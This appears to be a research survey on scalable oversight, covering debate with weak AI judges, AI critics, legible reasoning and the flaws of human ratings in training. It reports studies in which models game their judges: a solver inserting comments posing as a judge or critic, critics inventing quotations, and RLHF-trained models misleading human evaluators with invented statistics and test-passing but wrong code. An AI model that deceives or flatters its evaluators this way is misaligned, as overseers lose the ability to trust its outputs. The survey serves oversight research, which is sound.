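Carro and colleagues had only 92 human judges in their main debate experiment. AI judges make much larger samples affordable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a debate and its verdict cost between $0.003 and $1.55, depending on the models and not counting the disputed answer. Researchers can also vary the expertise gap by having the same debaters argue before a small model, a larger one and a copy of themselves.

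Using a weak model in place of a person assumes that both make the same mistakes. Similar average accuracy doesn't show that they do. If a person and a model are each right on 70% of two-answer questions but their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer only 58% of the time. Debaters that learned to exploit the model's errors might then have no effect on the person. One reason to doubt the assumption is that the AI personas of Rahman and colleagues scored eight points higher than real people.

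### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports the first broad test. Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and generated about five million model responses. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models acted as judges.

In three tasks the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the experiments with hidden stories. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge differed from them only in ability. The ninth task used images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

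Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Whether it beat the judge's own unaided answers depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against unaided answers, article hidden | Debate against unaided answers, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

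Kenton's team thinks Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability for debate to close. The two middle judges are therefore the best evidence, and they gained little or nothing from debate when they could see everything the debaters could. GPT-3.5's gain could easily be luck, because with no real effect there is still about a 19% chance that at least one of four such comparisons will reach *p* < 0.05. Even when the debate was about an article hidden from the judges, every judge did better when it could read the article instead.

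The team also tested a fairer version of consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would choose itself. When nothing was hidden, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. The AI judges missed many of its mistakes because they found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

On these questions, judges caught many more of the strong model's wrong choices in a debate, where an opponent attacked the chosen answer, than with the consultant. But they also rejected more of its right choices. Their overall accuracy was no higher than with the consultant, and for the weaker judges it was lower.

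Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mostly on the tasks with a hidden article. Khan and colleagues had found a larger effect, but they measured it only on stories.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues changed the format so that no model had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, chooses whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge sees the proposer's argument for the same solution without a critic.

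The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples and reproduce a grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution.

Since most solutions were correct, the researchers used macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

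Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. The last column of the table shows how often a judge who reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 × 100) | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
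| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers call the rule a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The figures on checking come from an AI reviewer whose labels no human verified.

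The first condition makes sense because a judge that relies on a critic ends up about as good as the critic, so a judge that is already that good has nothing to gain. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own score.

The researchers tested this by replacing the first pairing's judge with the model that had written and criticised the programs. The judge's score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after a debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3. Part of the original advantage also came from the judge's instructions, which told it to be suspicious of the proposer. With simpler instructions, the original judge did better without a critic, and debate's advantage halved to 7.3 points.

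One programming problem asked for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is higher than that. With three nodes it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should also have rejected 3 and 4. The judge first approved the program after running the examples in the problem. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried a new case and rejected the program.

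In another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out this exact case, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Debate mostly reduced one kind of error. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings under four procedures, and in 14 of these 20 settings, false positives made up at least 70% of the judge's mistakes, even though most solutions were correct and the judges had more chances to reject a correct one than to accept a wrong one. The six exceptions were the four settings with the weakest judge and the two in which Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 saw a solution with no argument for it.

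For the first pairing, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs when only the proposer spoke and about 33% after a debate with a critic. It rejected about 5% of correct programs in both cases. Adding a second proposer who defended a separate solution didn't bring a similar improvement, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from more text. Nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

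In an earlier experiment with another set of programming tasks, debate seemed to make a judge accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a list of every day from a start date through an end date, but its test accepted only lists that were one day shorter. An AI-assisted review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes were correct verdicts.

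### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Five pairings are too few to show how a judge's success changes with the size of the gap. To estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had many models play games in which one side tries to oversee the other. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then rated each model separately on how well it oversaw others and how well it evaded oversight.

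In a debate game run by Engels and colleagues, two models argued over questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods, and a third model judged. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading the judge. The researchers expected this result for debaters because each one faces an opponent.

They also used *Mafia*, a party game in which one player is secretly a killer and the others talk and vote on whom to eliminate. It tests whether a group can spot a liar in conversation. More capable models were better at both lying and catching liars, and the improvement was larger for catching liars.

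The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 rating points ahead, which means winning about 91% of votes against the weaker one. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so if two checks each succeed 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time. With the best number of checks, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia.

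Guessing gives 50% in debate, so an estimate of 51.7% means the judge does barely better than chance. According to Engels and colleagues, players who act at random almost never win the other games, so the Mafia figure can't be compared directly with the one for debate. Both figures are estimates from straight lines fitted to the ratings, not observed success rates. The models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be.

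### Training models to win over a judge

The debaters in these simulations followed instructions, but nobody had trained them to persuade the judge. Developers who adopt debate would train debaters using the judge's verdicts as a reward. Judge hacking is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having a model argue against itself about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judge accuracy improved, which was encouraging, but the judge was still missing a text, so a better debater could help by quoting it.

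Wells and colleagues (2026) moved to mathematics, where the judge can see the whole problem. They trained a model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a later paper by Kenton's team, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton's team notes that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues made them harder by limiting the length of the model's private reasoning.

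For their own experiment, published in August 2026, Kenton's team used harder competition mathematics. Their model initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, which could solve about 67%, but it soon overtook the judge. The team compared three sources of reward:

- In the single-judge condition, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
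- In the debate condition, a copy of the model first criticised the solution. The critic's reward was the share of votes against it.
- In the answer-key condition, a program compared the final answer with the key. This showed how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

The judge did not learn during training. In the single-judge condition, its approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model writing the solutions learned to include comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

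With a critic, the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as strongly as before, and the solutions did not become less accurate. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate training, 72.6% with single-judge training and 77.3% with training on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a single fallible judge instead of the answer key.

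The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from four debate runs and three single-judge runs. The stability matters more because, without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has started to fall and so won't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton's team thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

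Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. It was told to confirm correct solutions but wasn't rewarded for doing so, and late in training it rarely did. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the weaker judge, although earlier studies had found that extra rounds add little. Replies may be useful mainly when a judge can't check the critic's claims alone.

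In a separate test, the team rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though another version of it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' second condition, since being able to identify the right solution doesn't help a critic if its arguments don't change the judge's verdict.

The speed at which a model learns to fool its judge may depend on how far the judge's ability falls below the model's, or only on the judge's own ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 pairings of small models on school mathematics problems. The training was ordinary training on a single judge's approval, with no critic.

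The larger judge was harder to fool. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98% to 99% of wrong answers, up from about 50% at the start. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 47% to 54%, up from about 19%. When trained with the smaller judge, the weaker of the two trained models went from solving 33% of new problems to 9%. The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the larger judge accepted, every step was right until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

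In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over its model was fooled sooner. One would expect the opposite if the capability gap determined how soon a judge is fooled. These findings are preliminary because they come from a single author and very small models, nearly all the judges were at least as capable as the models they judged, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

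### Which results may hold for people

Debate's advantage over a consultant with an assigned answer probably holds for people, because human judges showed it too, with stories hidden from them and with claims about Covid-19. Debate's weak results when nothing is hidden from the judge are less likely to carry over to people. Kenton's team suspects that developers tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments, which would make AI judges worse at judging debates. The AI judges also knew many of the answers already. People who start with a mistaken belief have more to gain, and Carro and colleagues found that people improved after debates that made a small AI judge worse.

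Elasky and colleagues' better AI judges rejected more wrong answers after hearing a critic, without rejecting more right ones. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it may not hold for people. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors trusted experts less in general after hearing an opposing expert, whether or not the research was sound. People may also be unable to do the checking that made the critic useful. For example, someone who can't program may not be able to tell whether a program fails on an input of zero, and would then have to decide whether to trust the critic.

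Judge hacking is a risk with human judges too, but the particular tricks that models learned are poor evidence of what would work on people. Few human judges would approve a solution because it said the judge was convinced, and a person who saw the same trick a hundred times would probably notice. A model trained against people would instead learn to exploit human errors, and these simulations don't show how easily it could do that.

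Kenton's team points out that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the weaker model judges like a person, because it is the actual judge and its own errors shape the new model.

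## Experiments on people checking AI reasoning and explanations

People who use AI systems usually have to decide whether to believe a single answer with some reasoning attached, rather than choose between two experts' arguments. The reasoning may include a step they can check without knowing the answer, but it may also make a wrong answer more believable.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found both effects when they asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Half the claims were true, and their writers had tried to make all of them hard to judge. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx. A reader who has never heard of Hughes can see that this explanation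 supports the claim.

ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) wrote its explanations from ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who read the passages scored 73%, and those who read ChatGPT's explanation scored 74% in less than half the time. But people's accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right:

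| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less than half the time. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

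The last row of the table shows a test of a possible remedy. ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, much as in a one-turn debate. People accepted its mistakes less often, but they also doubted it more when it was right. The figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, below the 74% with a single explanation.

Much of this came from people trusting ChatGPT less. They sided with its original verdict on 73% of the claims where it was right and 44% of those where it was wrong, compared with 87% and 65% for people given the single explanation. The gap was therefore 29 points rather than 22, but with only 16 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

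Arguments on both sides don't help much when the dispute depends on a fact that the reader can't check. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that rank, while its argument against gave his rank as fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Fifth was correct, but some readers chose the invented figure. In the debates about hidden stories, software limited this problem by checking every quotation.

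Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept reacting to right and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table, a single explanation would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 60% of the time. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same readers would score about 84% with one explanation and 72% with arguments on both sides, while copying the model would score 95%. But the readers who saw both sides would catch 56% of the model's errors instead of 35%, and someone supervising the model cares about those errors. (A stronger model's mistakes may also be more convincing, in which case both groups would catch fewer.)

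### Length, confidence and persuasion

A longer explanation makes people more confident in an answer even if it doesn't help them judge whether it's correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely an AI model's answers were to be correct. The researchers measured discernment as how often people were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

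People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities were therefore a much better guide to which answers to trust than the explanations were.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, some were about 30, and some gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

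Discernment and calibration both improved when the researchers counted only explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, sounding unsure about low-probability answers and sure about high-probability ones. On multiple-choice questions, though, people's final answers became no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a layperson which of the other options is right. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

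Quantity also seems to matter in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

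The AI wrote about 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. We can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the restriction changed both.

None of these results measure how accurately people judge claims. Whether Britain should adopt a policy has no correct answer to score people against, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence hasn't made a mistake. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. This shows that the AI influenced people's behaviour, but not whether anyone believed something false.

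An automatic fact-checker assessed the claims in the policy conversations. The share of a speaker's claims that it rated inaccurate had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

People had no instructions to look for errors, so they might have caught more if they had tried. Nobody argued the other side, which makes these conversations closer to consultancy than to debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, but each of those debaters had an opponent, so the two results are compatible. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

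### Helping people find the mistakes

A person who can question a model can judge its answer by more than its first explanation. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this on two tasks where they expected a model to do better than most people but worse than specialists. One used exam questions from many subjects. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes at least 15 minutes to read.

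| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The participants worked out several ways to catch the model's mistakes. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then checked whether it was in the text. They learned to trust the model on history but not on arithmetic.

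These figures come from only four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each task because these two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising an AI on an unsolved problem could do. The feedback probably didn't help them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. Overconfidence is a more serious concern. When the four people's combined verdict on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time.

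Larger experiments have been less encouraging. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also questioned a model, but they would have scored higher by copying its direct answers. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't ask questions, and they scored a point or two below the models that advised them. Bowman and colleagues show that a few diligent people can outperform an unreliable assistant, but we shouldn't expect the same of the average rater.

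Another option is to give the evaluator a second AI that looks for faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw AI-written criticisms of an answer found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, in about the same time. They also rated the answers lower. Neither result is enough to show that they judged the answers better, because people who accepted imaginary faults would also report more flaws and give lower ratings.

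In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise computer code written by other models. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and evaluators preferred their criticisms to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

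Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. They could apparently reject some false alarms without also rejecting real bugs. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors did not show a similar ability to tell good claims from bad after hearing an opposing expert. One likely reason is that professional code reviewers can test whether an alleged bug is real.

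All these assistants date from 2022 to 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. A stronger critic should find more errors, but a stronger model's errors should also be harder to find, so we can't infer from the older trials how much a critic would help people now.

### Solutions that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

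People hired to check a model's solutions had 45 seconds for each. They could reliably tell whether solutions from earlier in its training were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as training continued. The decline was largest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a *verifier*, a much smaller model that predicts whether a solution is correct. The training went in rounds:

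1. The verifier learned from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The large model then practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did.
3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training mixture for the next round.

By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before any of this training, and the model solved substantially more problems than it had before. But it solved fewer than the version trained only on final answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

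Training a model to write for a small AI verifier also made its solutions clearer to people, which is encouraging because no human took part in the training. But people also seemed to become worse over the rounds at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. In both roles, the training needed an answer key, which doesn't exist for the problems where supervisors most need help. Most adults could check school mathematics given enough time, so the experiment is mainly about hurried readers and doesn't show that people could check work that is beyond them.

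### Right answers from invalid steps

Kirchner and colleagues told the people checking solutions to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. An answer can be right even when the reasoning doesn't support it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven AI models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of AI judges flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers as coming from a shortcut, such as a guess or a half-remembered formula.

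Those percentages are rough, because on a sample that human experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But at those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions actually used them.

Some of the shortcuts are also good evidence that the answer is right. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until it found a match. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so anyone who confirms that the six numbers are prime and that their product matches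 the given number has proved the answer.

Other solutions only look like proofs. In one, the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an AI judge accepted the claim. The human expert did the arithmetic and found it was 23² × 1867. Reading the solution more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, because the text described the right kind of check.

Another problem was to find the longest tour of 1,038 points spaced evenly around a circle, visiting every point once and returning to the start. We can measure the tour's length in steps around the circle. The model gave the maximum length for 2*m* points as 2*m*² − 2*m* + 2, checked this formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038.

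Suppose a rater checks the smallest case. With four points, *m* is 2 and the formula gives 6. Going from point 1 to 3, then to 2, 4 and back to 1 also takes 6 steps (2 + 1 + 2 + 1), and no other order takes more. The other two small cases work as well, so the rater accepts the formula. For 1,038 points, *m* is 519 and the formula gives 537,686, which is correct. A study that compared the rater's verdict with an answer key would therefore count the verdict as a success.

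But three small cases can't show that a formula holds for 1,038 points. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, two points divide the circle into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into as many as 16. A rater who accepts a pattern based on a few small cases will approve an answer of 32 regions for six points, although the maximum is 31.

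## What happens when AI is trained on fallible human ratings

A rater who approves 32 as the number of regions formed by joining six points on a circle has misjudged one answer. If a developer trains a model on that rating, the model may make the same kind of mistake for many other people. The harm from a wrong rating depends on how training turns raters' choices into a reward.

### From choices to a reward

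A reward model gives every answer a score, and the developer adjusts the scores until they predict which of two answers raters choose. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The difference between the two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer, the odds are 60 to 40, and the correct answer's score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

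| Raters who choose the correct answer | Its lead over the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | +2.20 |
| 75% | +1.10 |
| 60% | +0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | −0.20 |

At 45% the lead is negative, so training favours the wrong answer.

Training can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the most common penalty, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(lead ÷ penalty strength). Suppose the penalty strength is 0.1 and the model starts out giving each of two answers half the time. After ideal training, it gives the correct answer about 98% of the time if raters are right 60% of the time, but only about 12% of the time if they are right 45% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but it changes the model's behaviour in the same direction.

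Mediocre raters can therefore train a very accurate model, provided that they are right more often than not on each question. An average accuracy of 60% doesn't guarantee this. The judges in the earlier jury example averaged 60%, but their ratings would give the correct answer a lead of +1.10 on seven questions in ten and −1.10 on the other three, where a misconception misled them. More ratings would only make both estimates more precise, so the model would learn the misconception more reliably.

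Raters see most pairs of answers only once, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share. Random slips largely cancel out across thousands of comparisons, but a shared preference for an irrelevant feature does not. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 60% of the time when both sound equally confident, and a confident answer over a hesitant one 65% of the time when both are equally correct. If the two effects add up, correctness raises the log-odds of being chosen by 0.41 and confidence raises them by 0.62. A confident wrong answer then beats a hesitant correct one about 55% of the time. A model that can't give the correct answer can still increase its reward by sounding confident.

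### What raters reward besides being right

Confidence does seem to have this kind of effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers without showing them those instructions. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. (The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels aren't an impartial standard.)

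Raters may also give little weight to the factual errors they do notice. In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and a different group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may come across as more assertive.

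Ratings can also reward agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a model to predict from these which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though being truthful also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

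The same researchers then tested whether people prefer the truth to a persuasive falsehood. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and showed crowdworkers one reply that explained the mistake and another that convincingly agreed with it. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't fully explain this. They probably couldn't tell which reply was true. If so, even raters who care only about truth would sometimes reward replies that agree with a misconception.

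A more recent study by researchers at Meta suggests that ratings favour agreement less than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each answer validated what the user had said. They applied it to three sets of human ratings:

| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
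|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers imagining they are the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it often appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right about a fact. They think this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

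A weak preference can still matter in training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.36. That is nearly the lead a correct answer gets from raters who are right 60% of the time. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger when users made invalid moral claims than when they made valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, however, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when users made invalid moral claims. The preference therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they think their task is, although the datasets also contain different conversations.

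Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, caution that Arena votes "reflect voter preference, not correctness". They had five AI models judge 4,000 pairs of answers that Arena visitors had voted on. Two large Claude models agreed with the voters less often than a smaller one did. Larger models might give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this. Without an answer key, we can't tell which is wrong when a voter and a model disagree.

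Collecting more verdicts also didn't make a biased judge agree with the voters. The voters had a clear favourite in each of the 23 pairs of AI systems examined. Up to 100 human votes were enough to identify the favourite reliably in all 23 pairs, but up to 100 verdicts from GPT-6 Luna, one of the AI judges, failed to do so in 16 of them.

### People accepting more wrong answers after training

These studies show that ratings reward the wrong things to some extent, but not that training on them makes a model better at fooling people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does by having people check a model's answers from before and after this training.

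The experimenters used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

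The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they imitated human raters instead. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

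| | Reading, trained on ratings of arguments | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed after training, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading condition and 18.3 points in programming. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A developer who looked only at how often people accepted the answers would have concluded that the models had improved.

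The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied on running tests. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The time limits may still have mattered, since people with an hour might have found many more errors. But Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it.

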